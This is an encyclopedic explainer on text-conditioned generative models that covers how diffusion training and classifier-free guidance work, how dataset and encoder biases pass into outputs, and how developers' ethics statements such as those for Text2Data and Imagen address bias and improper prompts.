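# Improper prompts and inherited dataset bias in text-conditioned generative models

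## How a text-conditioned generator works and where the two risks enter

A text-conditioned generative model is a machine-learning model that produces data to match a written description. The best-known ones make images. For example, a user types "a corgi wearing a bow tie and a birthday hat", and the model returns a picture of that dog. The same approach also produces video, sound, molecules, human motion, time series and tables. Whatever it outputs, such a model is called a "text-to-data system". Salesforce's *Introducing Text2Data* uses the looser label "text-to-anything". The text the user supplies is the prompt.

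Developers of these systems commonly acknowledge two risks. The output may repeat biases in the training data, and users may ask for harmful or illegal content. These risks enter at different points, and locating them requires some knowledge of how the system works.

### A distribution over outputs

Formally, the model draws a sample x from p(x|c), the probability distribution of data items x given a text c. *Text2Data* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) defines the task this way for molecules, motions and time series. For example, c might describe a molecule with a very low heat capacity, or a series that stays level and then climbs. In an image generator, x is a grid of pixels and c is a phrase.

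Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average of −log p(x|c) over the dataset, which means giving high probability to the items that accompany each text. If nine in ten pictures captioned "chief executive" show a man, a model that meets this objective perfectly will show a man in nine of ten outputs for that prompt, without any malfunction. An inherited bias is a skew in the outputs that comes from a skew in the training data. When the skew is larger in the outputs than in the data, it is called bias amplification.

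### From caption to sample

Diffusion models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, approximate p(x|c) by learning to remove noise. They train on data paired with text captions, and the source of the captions depends on the size of the dataset. *Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) lists the main image collections. For MS-COCO, crowd workers wrote about 1.5 million captions for some 330,000 images. LAION-5B, the largest of the public LAION datasets of web image links and captions, holds 5.85 billion pairs from a web crawler. That is too many to caption by hand, so the text usually comes from the alt-text in a web page's code, which describes an image for people who cannot see it.

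*Boogu-Image-0.1* (Boogu team, 2026), an account of building an open image model, points out that a generator has little chance of learning a concept that no caption describes. Many developers now have a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) write the captions. Mid-sized ones miscount objects and invent attributes, and the generator inherits these errors. The captions can therefore be skewed even when the images are balanced.

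The text encoder then turns the caption into numbers that the generator can use. For *GLIDE*, an early diffusion model from OpenAI, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) trained their own encoder, which made up about 1.2 billion of the model's 3.5 billion parameters. More often, developers use an existing language model, as the Boogu team do with Qwen3-VL-8B and Wang and colleagues do with T5. Such an encoder typically stays frozen while the generator trains, though Wang and colleagues adjust the last layer of theirs. Later stages cannot recover information that a frozen encoder discards. The encoder also has associations from its own training data, which the generator's developer may never have examined.

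Nichol and colleagues found a similar problem with another borrowed component, a public copy of CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a caption. They used it to guide sampling from a small version of GLIDE that they had trained on filtered images. CLIP was trained on unfiltered data, and the two models together could produce some of the hateful imagery that the filter was meant to prevent.

With the pairs and the encoder in place, training proceeds by noising. The procedure takes a data item x, picks a step t between 1 and T at random, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

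xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The coefficient ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows, so the item is nearly intact at small t and almost entirely noise at t = T. The network receives the noisy item xₜ, the step t and the encoded caption c, and estimates the noise ε as e(xₜ, c). Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − e(xₜ, c)‖². To estimate the noise accurately, the network has to learn what items with that caption tend to look like, so that it can distinguish the item from the noise.

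Sampling reverses the noising process. It starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise, and repeats. Nichol and colleagues used 150 steps for the sample images from their base model. A different starting noise gives a different output for the same prompt. Bias is therefore a property of many outputs together, so a single picture of a male chief executive is not evidence of it.

Some current systems use methods other than diffusion in this strict sense. *Generation Navigator* (2026) also lists rectified flow, which learns a direct path from noise to data, and autoregressive generation, which builds the item piece by piece. These methods also fit a distribution to pairs of text and data, so the argument about inherited bias applies to them.

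### Guidance

Samples drawn in this plain way often match the prompt loosely. Most diffusion systems correct for that with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training, the developer replaces some captions with an empty text (20 per cent of them in GLIDE's fine-tuning, a further round of training after the main one), so that one network can estimate the noise with or without a description. At each sampling step it does both, and the sampler combines the two estimates:

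e = e(x, null) + s · [e(x, c) − e(x, null)]

The bracket contains the difference that the text makes to the estimate, and the guidance scale s multiplies it. At s = 0 the text has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Above 1, the sampler moves further in the direction of the prompt than the network's estimate would take it. Outputs then match the text more closely but vary less, a trade-off that *Generative Models* (2026), a recent overview, describes as standard. Developers accept it because people prefer the results. In GLIDE's human comparisons, the photorealism rating (an Elo score, as in chess) rose from −88.6 without guidance to 82.7 at s = 3.

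The loss of variety matters for bias. In the idealised case, guidance samples from a distribution proportional to p(x) · [p(x|c)/p(x)]ˢ, which favours items that are especially typical of the text. In an invented dataset where half of all people but four in five nurses are women, the prompt "a nurse" produces a woman 80 per cent of the time at s = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at s = 3. If four in five people in the whole dataset were women, the figure would stay at 80 per cent for any s, because the word "nurse" would carry no information about gender. On this account, guidance strengthens the association between a text and a trait but does not change a skew that runs evenly through the data.

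Real samplers follow the idealised formula only roughly, but observed results show the same tendency. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows guided samples clustering in the centre of a simple two-dimensional distribution, and Nichol and colleagues report that guidance amplified their model's biases.

### Language models in front of the generator

Some newer image systems use a language model to rewrite the prompt before it reaches the text encoder. The Boogu team call this common practice among open models. In their example, the request "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" becomes a long specification with a navy chalkboard, a shopping cart and a rocket. The text c that reaches the generator therefore differs from what the user wrote. If someone asks for "a traditional breakfast", the rewriter may specify one culture's breakfast, which can introduce another skew. It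 can also remove unsafe parts of a request.

### Two separate risks

An improper prompt asks for content that is illegal, harmful or against the provider's rules. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) covers sexually explicit content, violence, harmful stereotypes, self-harm and hate speech.

The five open models in that assessment often produced harmful images in response to such prompts. Some had built-in safety mechanisms, and users had altered others to bypass content restrictions. What counts as improper depends on the setting. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) note in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different limits.

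Inherited bias can appear without an improper prompt. For the filtered version of GLIDE, Nichol and colleagues removed images of people from the training data, along with many violent images and hate symbols. The model still generated more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and "a religious place" often produced Western stereotypes. Checking the wording of these prompts would not have prevented the bias, because none of them asked for a stereotype.

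Conversely, balancing a dataset does not protect against improper prompts. It changes how often things appear when the prompt leaves them open, but does not remove the model's ability to depict them. A dataset could show women and men equally often in every occupation and still contain pictures of wounds, and a model trained on it could draw wounds on request. Generators also combine things they learned separately, such as the corgi and the hat, so a user can place a real person in an invented scene even if every training image was harmless.

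The two risks overlap when the training data contains sexual or violent material. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on 2.32 billion English image-text pairs from LAION-5B and kept the images that LAION had marked as potentially inappropriate. Schramowski and colleagues searched the training data for the 100 images closest to "japanese body" and found explicit nudity in 90 per cent, compared with an average of 22 per cent across 50 countries. They then generated 100 images for each of the same countries with the prompt "[country] body" and used an automatic classifier to count explicit nudes. The average was 35 per cent, and the figure for Japan was over 75 per cent.

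The authors chose the wording because it is ambiguous, so some nudity is unsurprising. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the gap between countries, which follows the pattern in the data. The figures do not establish amplification, though, because a search for the nearest images does not count the images the model learned from for that phrase. *No Safe Dose* (2026) addresses the causal question more directly, using text-to-image models trained to study the effect of unsafe data.

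### Socioeconomic and entity bias

Developers repeatedly mention two kinds of inherited bias in their statements. Socioeconomic bias is a skew in how a model represents groups, places or occupations of different wealth or social standing. It can appear in an image's background even when it doesn't show in the people. Katirai and colleagues cite work by Bianchi and others in which background houses and cars reproduced stereotypes about class, race and gender.

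Entity bias is a skew in how often particular named things, such as people, firms, places or brands, appear, or in what they are associated with. The time-series data in *Text2Data* can illustrate this, although the paper does not discuss them as an example. Wang and colleagues split the price histories of 24 assets, including Apple, Walmart, Coca-Cola and Bitcoin, into 120-day stretches. Most of the assets are large American companies, and firms that have been listed longer supply more stretches. A model trained on this set therefore gets few examples of how a small or failing company's shares behave, and this gap is not apparent from a prompt that names no company.

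Developers often use these words without defining them. Wang and colleagues mention both biases in their ethical statement but don't define them, so a reader can't tell what a test for either would measure.

### Where a developer can intervene

The path from dataset to output offers five places to act, in this order:

1. At the dataset, developers can examine what it contains, remove or add examples, and correct captions. This can reduce both risks, though a filter may introduce a skew of its own.
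2. In training, they choose the text encoder and the objective, and can fine-tune the model afterwards. Katirai and colleagues observe that optimising for image quality alone tends to leave fairness out of account.
3. At the prompt, a system can block a request or rewrite it before generation. A block works only if the wording gives the problem away, which "japanese body" does not.
4. During sampling, developers can lower the guidance scale or add a term that pushes the output away from a described concept, as Schramowski and colleagues do.
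5. At the output, a classifier can examine the finished item and withhold it. This can catch a nude image that nobody requested, but a single acceptable picture gives it no sign of a skew across thousands.

A company that runs the model on its own servers controls all five. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whoever runs it controls the last three. Stable Diffusion came with an output classifier, yet Schramowski and colleagues found that the website lexica.art generated images the classifier would have withheld. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, which can undo the developer's choices about data and training.

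## What developers say about bias and improper prompts

Developers usually acknowledge these risks in an ethics statement near the end of a research paper, or in a model card, a document that comes with a released model and describes its limits. These statements range from three sentences to more than a page. Some developers have tested for the risks they name, but most have not.

### Text2Data's ethics statement

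Text2Data is Salesforce's method for training a generator when few of the examples have captions. Wang and colleagues include a three-sentence "ethical statement" after the appendix of their extended paper. They first name their data sources, stock prices from Yahoo Finance and public datasets of molecules and human motion. They then write that their implementation, like other text-to-data models, "will likely reflect the socioeconomic and entity biases inherent in datasets that we use". Finally, they say they cannot control what users type, which "may contain improper contents".

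Wang and colleagues published a nine-page version of the paper in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in 2025. Its references come right after the conclusion, so someone who reads only that version is unlikely to see the warning.

Wang and colleagues do not report measuring or trying to reduce either bias. Their introduction mentions bias in general terms, listing it with poor quality, overfitting and lack of diversity as a result of training with few captions. Their experiments evaluate the outputs' quality, diversity and match to the text.

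Katirai and colleagues give two reasons why developers of large image generators may leave such a gap: the size of web datasets makes them inherently hard to document, and companies may not want to publish details of data they have invested heavily in. Neither reason applies to Text2Data, since its data is public and its appendix names every asset behind the price series. Adding a tally of those assets by country or industry would have taken little work.

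The sentence about prompts is accurate but vague. A typical Text2Data prompt describes a molecule's heat capacity or the number of peaks in a price series. Wang and colleagues give no example of an improper prompt, so it is unclear whether they meant a request for a poisonous compound, offensive language in the prompt itself, or something else.

### The notice in the code repository

In a second notice, found in a copy of the project's code repository, *Text2Data-private*, Salesforce describes the release as "for research purposes only in support of an academic paper". It says it has not designed or evaluated its models, datasets and code for every later use. It recommends that users check accuracy, safety and fairness before deploying the model, and take particular care where errors could affect people's lives, rights or safety. A separate licence statement leaves users to work out their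 obligations under the original datasets' terms.

The wording is a company template. ScanCode, a public database of software licences, lists nearly identical text as a standard ethics disclaimer from Salesforce (2025) and links it to the repository of CodeGen, a model that writes computer code. This probably explains why the Text2Data copy contains advice on "deploying this model", although the repository's own description covers two Python files and no trained model. Those files implement a training procedure that other developers can add to their own generators. The notice does not mention socioeconomic bias, entity bias or improper prompts.

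Salesforce was less cautious in a blog post promoting the method, writing that it opens "new avenues for research and application in specialized domains". A developer in one of those domains would learn only from the repository notice that the company had not evaluated the code for such work.

### Imagen's fuller statement

Saharia, Chan and colleagues at Google had published a much more detailed statement in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced the image generator Imagen. They trained Imagen on about 860 million image-text pairs, some 400 million of them from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller relative of LAION-5B. The paper's discussion of limitations and societal impact covers harassment, misinformation, the use of people's data without their awareness or consent, and stereotypes that would most harm groups already facing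 discrimination.

Imagen's developers trace its bias to the training data and the text encoder. They filtered part of the data to remove pornography and toxic language, but they also used LAION-400M, in which an outside audit had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The text encoder is a large version of the language model T5, which was trained on uncurated web text, and they say Imagen inherits that model's social biases too. Text2Data uses a smaller T5, and Wang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 reword their captions, but in their statement they attribute bias only to the datasets.

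Saharia and colleagues also examined Imagen's outputs. They report an overall tendency to show people with lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes. They found cultural biases in images of activities, events and objects too. They give no figures because the findings come from small internal checks, and they leave a full analysis to future work.

Saharia and colleagues built DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, and had people compare eight images from one model with eight from another. The categories include colour, counting, spatial relations and rare words, but the paper describes none for social bias. The team explains that few methods for evaluating such bias in image generators existed at the time.

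In one of their tests, raters saw an Imagen image next to a real one with the same caption and chose the more realistic. They picked Imagen's about 39 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that they could not tell the difference. When the researchers left out prompts that mention people, the figure rose to about 44 per cent. Imagen's images of people were therefore less realistic than its images of other subjects, but these averages cannot show whether it depicted some groups less realistically than others.

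Saharia and colleagues also warn that generative models may drop modes, meaning that rarer kinds of item disappear from the outputs, and that this could compound the effects of a biased dataset. Their paper introduces a sampling technique that allows much stronger guidance than earlier systems could use, and stronger guidance could worsen this loss of variety. They do not report testing how the technique affects which people or cultures appear.

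Saharia and colleagues responded by withholding the code and offering no public demo. They also cautioned developers against putting text-to-image models into user-facing tools without close attention to the training data. Withholding a model addresses improper prompts as well as bias, because outsiders cannot enter prompts, but it also keeps them from checking the developers' account. Saharia and colleagues acknowledged this drawback and said they would look for a way to release the model that balances external auditing against the risks of open access.

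The warning came shortly before these models reached the public. According to Katirai and colleagues, the open-weight Stable Diffusion followed Imagen by two months. Google prevented misuse of Imagen by withholding it, but this did not keep similar capabilities from the public. Because Stable Diffusion was open, Schramowski and colleagues could count nude images by country, which nobody outside Google could have done with Imagen.

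Stable Diffusion also came with a model card. Katirai and colleagues cite its figures for training version 1.1, which took 150,000 hours of processor time and produced emissions equivalent to 11,250 kg of carbon dioxide. They found such disclosure for only one other image generator, DALL-E mini. Yet these figures are among the easier things to document, because developers can work them out from their own records. To measure bias, they have to choose prompts, decide which groups to compare and find a way to classify the people in the images.

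### Short statements in text generation

In *DuNST*, Feng, Yi and colleagues (2022) describe a model they trained to produce text with a chosen sentiment, topic or level of toxicity. In a single paragraph, they warn that a model trained on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, may produce offensive language. They also identify a likely misuse, since users who can ask for inoffensive text can also ask for offensive text. They expect more convincing fake news and fake film reviews, and suggest that developers could use the generated text to train fake-news detectors. In their experiments, they measured toxicity with an automatic classifier, but only to test how well the model avoids it.

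In *Learning to Transfer Prompts for Text Generation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2022) raise similar concerns in more general terms. They name deliberate misuse and stereotyped output, and say that harmful uses are hard to anticipate because people repurpose models in unexpected ways. They suggest assessing security risks and developing a common vocabulary for discussing bias. Saharia and colleagues also called for a shared vocabulary of harms that year. Two years later, Wang and colleagues referred to "socioeconomic and entity biases" without defining them, which suggests that the field still lacked such a vocabulary.

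| Statement | Risks named | Measurement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ethical statement | Socioeconomic and entity bias; improper prompts | None | None |
| *Text2Data-private*, repository notice | Accuracy, safety and fairness; high-risk uses | None | Research-only notice; advice to users to run their own checks |
| Saharia and colleagues | Stereotypes, harassment, misinformation, lack of consent | Internal checks for bias, without figures; ratings of realism with and without people | Filtering of part of the data; no release of code or demo |
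| Feng and colleagues | Toxic output, deliberate misuse, disinformation, social bias | Toxicity, in a test of detoxification | Suggested use of the outputs in fake-news detection |
| Li and colleagues | Deliberate misuse, stereotyped output | None | Suggestions for future work |

### How common such statements are

Many papers do not discuss bias or improper prompts. Barnett (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, reviewed 884 papers on models that generate music and speech. About 575 of them (65 per cent) mention a positive effect the work could have, but fewer than 10 per cent (at most 88 papers) discuss any negative effect. Most authors found room for the benefits, so lack of space does not explain the gap well. The few who discuss harms raise serious ones, including fraud, deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) and copyright infringement.

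In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every submission to include a section on the work's broader impact, "both positive and negative". *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that authors told the organisers they wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to write about it. The organisers then replaced the compulsory section with a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative impacts. They still expected a discussion, but let authors choose its form.

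The 2020 rule produced a large body of statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analyzes hundreds of them by theme, sorting the good and bad consequences that authors described and their recommendations for reducing harm. This kind of analysis can show what researchers think of when they have to write a statement, but not whether they had tested for the harms they listed or whether anyone later acted on their recommendations.

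### Boilerplate or useful warning

Some critics see short disclosures as boilerplate that shifts responsibility from the developer to someone else. The Text2Data documents fit this description closely. The phrase "like other text-to-data models" would suit any paper in the field, and Salesforce attached nearly the same notice to a code-writing model. The documents also attribute the bias to the datasets and the improper content to users, and they leave evaluation to whoever deploys the model.

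Defenders reply that a disclosure informs later users, and that a research group releasing a method cannot control how people use it. They are largely right about improper prompts. Other developers run the Text2Data code on their own machines, with their own generators and data, so Wang and colleagues never see the prompts. If Wang and colleagues had built a filter into the code, anyone who downloaded it could delete the filter. They could still have said which uses worried them, as Feng and colleagues did.

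The defence is much weaker for dataset bias. Wang and colleagues chose the data, trained the model on it and had access to the outputs. They computed six features of each generated price series, such as its variance and number of peaks, to check whether it matched the prompt. They could have used the same features to compare how often each kind of series appeared in the outputs and in the training data. This would have shown whether the model exaggerated any skew in those features, though it would not have measured socioeconomic bias, which they would first have had to define.

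Barnett's figures partly support those who defend brief disclosures. Audio researchers who don't include one usually say nothing at all, and even a vague warning alerts readers that a problem may exist. But neither her count nor a thematic analysis can show that readers respond to such warnings. Testing that would require following people who reuse a model or its code to see whether they change anything.

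Saharia and colleagues say that the audit of LAION-400M informed their judgement that Imagen was unsuitable for public use. They could act on the audit because the auditors had reported particular kinds of content in a particular dataset. Feng and colleagues' remark about Jigsaw is similarly useful, because a later developer can clean or replace that dataset. Someone who adopts Text2Data learns only that some bias is likely, and would have to examine the molecules, movements and companies in the data to find it.

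## How bias in training data passes into a model

Bias can reach a generator through its training images, their captions and its text encoder, and guidance can then strengthen it. Researchers have traced these routes most closely for gender in image generators, partly because the LAION datasets are public. Their studies rely on software that labels people as women or men by appearance. These labels may differ from how the people identify, and the software has no label for anyone who is neither.

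### Who appears in the data, and with which words

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in almost all of LAION-400M, one of Imagen's training datasets. Earlier studies had mostly covered small parts of LAION or only its captions.

Some of LAION's image links stop working over time, so the team used a copy from September 2022 that still held about 376 million pairs. An object detector drew boxes around 277 million people. The team discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left 199,931,986 people in about 108 million images.

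To label gender, they had three vision-language models sort 3 million boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They then trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes to which all three models gave the same label (or two of the three, for some "mixed" boxes), and used it to label everyone. For race and ethnicity, they used seven categories and searched the captions for related countries and terms. They kept a person as a training example only if all three models assigned the category that the search terms suggested.

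The gender classifier was right on 97.2 per cent of held-out images and the race classifier on 87.4 per cent. The answers counted as correct in these tests came from the same three models, so the scores partly measure agreement with those models. On two existing datasets, the gender classifier scored 95 and 90 per cent.

About 42 per cent of the boxes show men, 35 per cent show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The classifier could not assign a race for more than half of the boxes. It labelled about 28 per cent of all boxes as White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group, so White people are a majority of those who received a label.

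These totals affect what a model generates when a prompt includes little detail about the person. The difference between the people generated for "nurse" and "engineer" depends instead on the words that accompany images of each group. Girrbach and colleagues therefore searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share of the matching images was 57 per cent higher than their share of the dataset. The share was 206 per cent higher, or about three times as large, for people perceived as Middle Eastern, and 51 per cent higher for people perceived as Black. It was 22 per cent lower for both White and East Asian people.

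The captions also differ in tone. Among non-neutral captions, the team classed 33 per cent of those for images of men as negative, compared with 21 per cent for women. People perceived as Middle Eastern had the highest share of any group, at 40 per cent.

A caption describes a whole image, so a crime word in it does not show that a person in the image is a suspect. The person may be a victim, a judge or a reporter. A generator trained on pairs of images and captions also lacks this context, and can learn to associate the word with the person's demographic group whatever the person's role.

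The images are also skewed in what they show around people. The team had a vision-language model describe each person and looked for recurring topics in the descriptions. Weapons and the military were among the topics most closely tied to Middle Eastern men, markets and fruit to Southeast Asian women, and pregnancy and flowers to White women.

### How well the data predicts the model

Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether the counts predict what models do. They started with thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they selected the images that have the word in their captions and show only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these images that show women.

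The researchers measured gender bias in two kinds of model. For versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, they compared how similar the model rated each word to images of women and to images of men, and took the difference. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, they generated 742,000 images from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They kept only images that showed one person whose gender was clear, aiming for 100 per word from each model, and calculated the share of women.

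They then fitted a straight line to predict each model's bias from the data's bias. For CLIP, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which images represented women and men, and was highest with images from LAION itself. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. The CLIP fits were weaker for a second list of more general words, many of which often appear in captions that are not about people.

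R² is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. Some words produce many more women than others, and about 60–70 per cent of that variation follows how often each word accompanies women in the dataset. In the paper's words, direct co-occurrence can "linearly explain" this share of gender bias.

The figure does not mean that a balanced dataset would remove 60–70 per cent of the bias, since nobody retrained the models on altered data. It also does not measure amplification. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even split, so that 60 per cent women in the data became 70 per cent in the outputs and 40 per cent became 30, R² would be 1 despite the exaggeration.

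The remaining 30–40 per cent does not measure bias that the model introduces, either. Some of it is noise, because with 100 images per word, chance alone can easily move the share of women by five points. Some may come from relationships that a straight line cannot fit, or from associations that pass through other words. Stable Diffusion's result has another source of error, because its developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, and the test relies on LAION-400M having a similar mix of people and words.

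The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appear often enough with non-white people. This scarcity could bias a model's outputs, and it also makes any such bias hard to trace to the data.

### What captions leave out

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They also sampled 500 training images whose captions mention the occupation, and measured how far the share of women was from 50 per cent in each set.

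On average, the outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.4 were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than its training images. This is surprising because training rewards a model for matching its data.

This is largely because of how people write captions. On average, 59.5 per cent of the captions for an occupation state the person's gender, and the share is higher when that gender is unusual for the job. Captions mention gender for 68 per cent of female mechanics but only 30 per cent of male ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 mechanics in a dataset are women. At those rates, about 6 women and 56 men have captions that don't mention gender, so women make up only about a tenth of that group. A prompt that says only "mechanic" resembles these captions, and a model that reproduces the group's proportions will show women in about a tenth of its images.

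The same word can also refer to different things in captions and prompts. In training captions, "president" may refer to the head of a business association or a basketball team, while the prompt "A photo of the face of a president" mostly produces images of national leaders. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the captions closest in wording to each prompt. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

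| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Sample without words that state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without words that state gender | 4.35 |
| Original sample, with the captions also used as prompts | 0.68 |

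About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts and don't state gender. The last figure in the table is low partly because many of those captions state a gender, which the model reproduces 98.41 per cent of the time. Among captions that don't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points, a sixth of the original figure. This is a better estimate of what the model adds when the text leaves gender open.

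Amplification also depends on the wording of the prompt. With both adjustments to the captions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A test that uses only one prompt can therefore misrepresent a model's gender bias for an occupation.

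These results explain much of the gap between the data and the outputs, but the outputs are still skewed. People usually write short prompts, so the images they get reflect the more skewed part of the data. A developer who counts all the female mechanics in a dataset will overestimate how many the model produces. The same problem affects the test by Girrbach and colleagues, whose counts combine captions that state gender with captions that don't. This may account for some of the variation that their fitted line didn't explain.

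### What the text encoder already associates

Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the effect of Stable Diffusion's text encoder from that of its image data. The encoder comes from CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not published.

Researchers can examine an encoder's associations without generating any images. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) compares CLIP's encodings of 12 occupations with its encodings of their male and female versions, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. "Firefighter" scores 0.971 with the male version and 0.919 with the female one. "Nurse" scores 0.951 with the male version and 0.973 with the female one. Nine of the 12 occupations are closer to the male version.

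*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) reports the same bias in three versions of Stable Diffusion, which use two different encoders between them. Prompts that don't mention gender are closer to masculine prompts than to feminine ones, and the difference persists while the model removes noise from the image.

An encoder's gender bias does not always match the images. In the CLIP table, "librarian" is slightly closer to the male version (0.962) than to the female version (0.951). Yet Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced mostly feminine-looking librarians. Their prompt described "a friendly librarian at a cozy library", and the extra words may have contributed. Or CLIP may treat the male version of most jobs as the default, in which case the order of the occupations,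 from firefighter to nurse, is more informative than which side of zero each one falls on.

*FAIRT2V* (2026) measures how far CLIP's encodings of 16 occupations lean male or female, and reports that this lean correlates with the gender shift in generated videos. The generator receives the same encoding at every denoising step, which could reinforce the lean. The paper concludes that the text pathway is the main source of demographic bias in these models. The correlation alone is weak support for this, because a generator trained on stereotyped videos would lean the same way even with a neutral encoder.

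*LightFair* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it changed the encoder. Reducing the bias in the encodings made the images less biased as well. The paper also found that the network that estimates the noise amplified the encoder's bias, so the encoder was not the only cause.

Girrbach and colleagues found that CLIP's bias also follows the words and people in its training data, which suggests that an encoder's associations come from that data. An encoder and a generator trained on similar web pages can each learn the same stereotype. The 60–70 per cent figure for Stable Diffusion therefore does not show how much the generator learned from its images and how much it received through the encoder.

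### What guidance does to a skew

The idealised formula for guidance at scale s can also be written as p(x) · p(c|x)ˢ, where p(c|x) is how likely the caption c is for an image x. This form makes it easy to calculate how guidance affects a skew.

Suppose that men and women are equally common in a dataset, and that an image of a man is twice as likely as an image of a woman to have the caption "engineer". With a guidance scale of s, the ratio of men to women in the outputs for "engineer" is then 2ˢ to 1. Men make up 67 per cent of the engineers at s = 1, where guidance has no effect, 89 per cent at s = 3, and more than 99 per cent at s = 7.5, the default for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

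This calculation treats all images of men alike. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the idealised ratio between groups stays the same at every guidance scale if the caption's likelihood has the same distribution within each group.

Guidance favours the group that contains the most typical examples, even when the two groups have the same average likelihood. For example, suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of images of women and men, and that "engineer" has a relative likelihood of 2 for every image of a woman, 3 for half the images of men and 1 for the other half. Both averages are 2, so s = 1 gives an even split. At s = 3, the images of women have a weight of 8 and the images of men have an average weight of 14, so 64 per cent of the engineers are men.

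Real sampling only approximates these proportions because the formula describes the noisy images at a single step. A sampler that applies it at every step will not, in general, produce finished images in the same ratio. Researchers have therefore varied the guidance scale and counted the resulting images.

Kim and colleagues first used a dataset of handwritten digits whose bias they could set exactly. Each digit represented an occupation, and its colour, red or green, represented gender. The share of red ranged from 20 per cent for one digit to 80 per cent for another. Without guidance, the model's outputs closely matched the training shares, differing by about 2 percentage points. The gap grew with the guidance scale, with about two-thirds of the increase occurring between the two lowest settings. Guidance therefore caused most of the amplification in this experiment.

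They also found large shifts in full-sized image generators. They tested 33 occupations in FLUX.2, an image model from Black Forest Labs, at five guidance scales from 1 to 5. The gap between the highest and lowest share of women for an occupation averaged 15.9 percentage points. Two people who use the same model and prompt can therefore get noticeably different proportions of women if they choose different guidance scales.

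The shift also differed between male- and female-dominated jobs. The team compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, using four wordings for each, and used American workforce statistics to identify the majority gender in each occupation. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased that gender's share in 96.2 per cent of cases for male-dominated jobs, but only 39.6 per cent for female-dominated ones.

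Their explanation is that guidance moves the output away from what the model produces for an empty prompt, which for FLUX.2 appears to be more women than men. In their data, occupations above 63 per cent women tended to gain women as guidance increased, and those below it tended to lose them. Suppose a model shows 63 per cent women for an empty prompt and 55 per cent for some occupation. The idealised formula gives 39 per cent women for that occupation at s = 3, so guidance turns a female majority into a male one.

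Kim and colleagues tested this explanation by shifting the encoding of the empty prompt towards "male". The tipping point moved to 50 per cent, and the difference between the two kinds of occupation narrowed. A model can therefore show more women overall and still exaggerate male stereotypes at the settings people normally use.

The results for race showed no simple pattern. In Stable Diffusion 3, stronger guidance raised the largest racial group's share in images of authors but lowered it in images of singers and scientists.

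Rahman and colleagues varied guidance in Stable Diffusion 1.5 for three prompts, scored how masculine the people looked, and found large differences between prompts. Lawyers scored high and librarians low across the range of guidance, while scientists stayed fairly close to an even split. The formula would predict the result for scientists if the prompt is about equally likely for men and women.

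Other sampling settings also affect bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained models on datasets with a known bias and found that the same model could show less bias than its data at low guidance and more at high guidance. When they increased the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men in images for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent, with no change to the model or the prompt. The image quality score stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising.

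These findings make amplification harder to measure, because a figure for a model's bias applies only to the settings that produced it. Seshadri and colleagues made the texts comparable but did not isolate the effect of guidance, so the remaining 2.05 points of amplification may come partly from the sampler.

### Bias in combined concepts

Girrbach and colleagues made their counts for each word separately and left for future work how other words in the same captions affect a model's bias. Most real prompts combine several concepts, and their combined effect can differ from what one would expect from each word alone.

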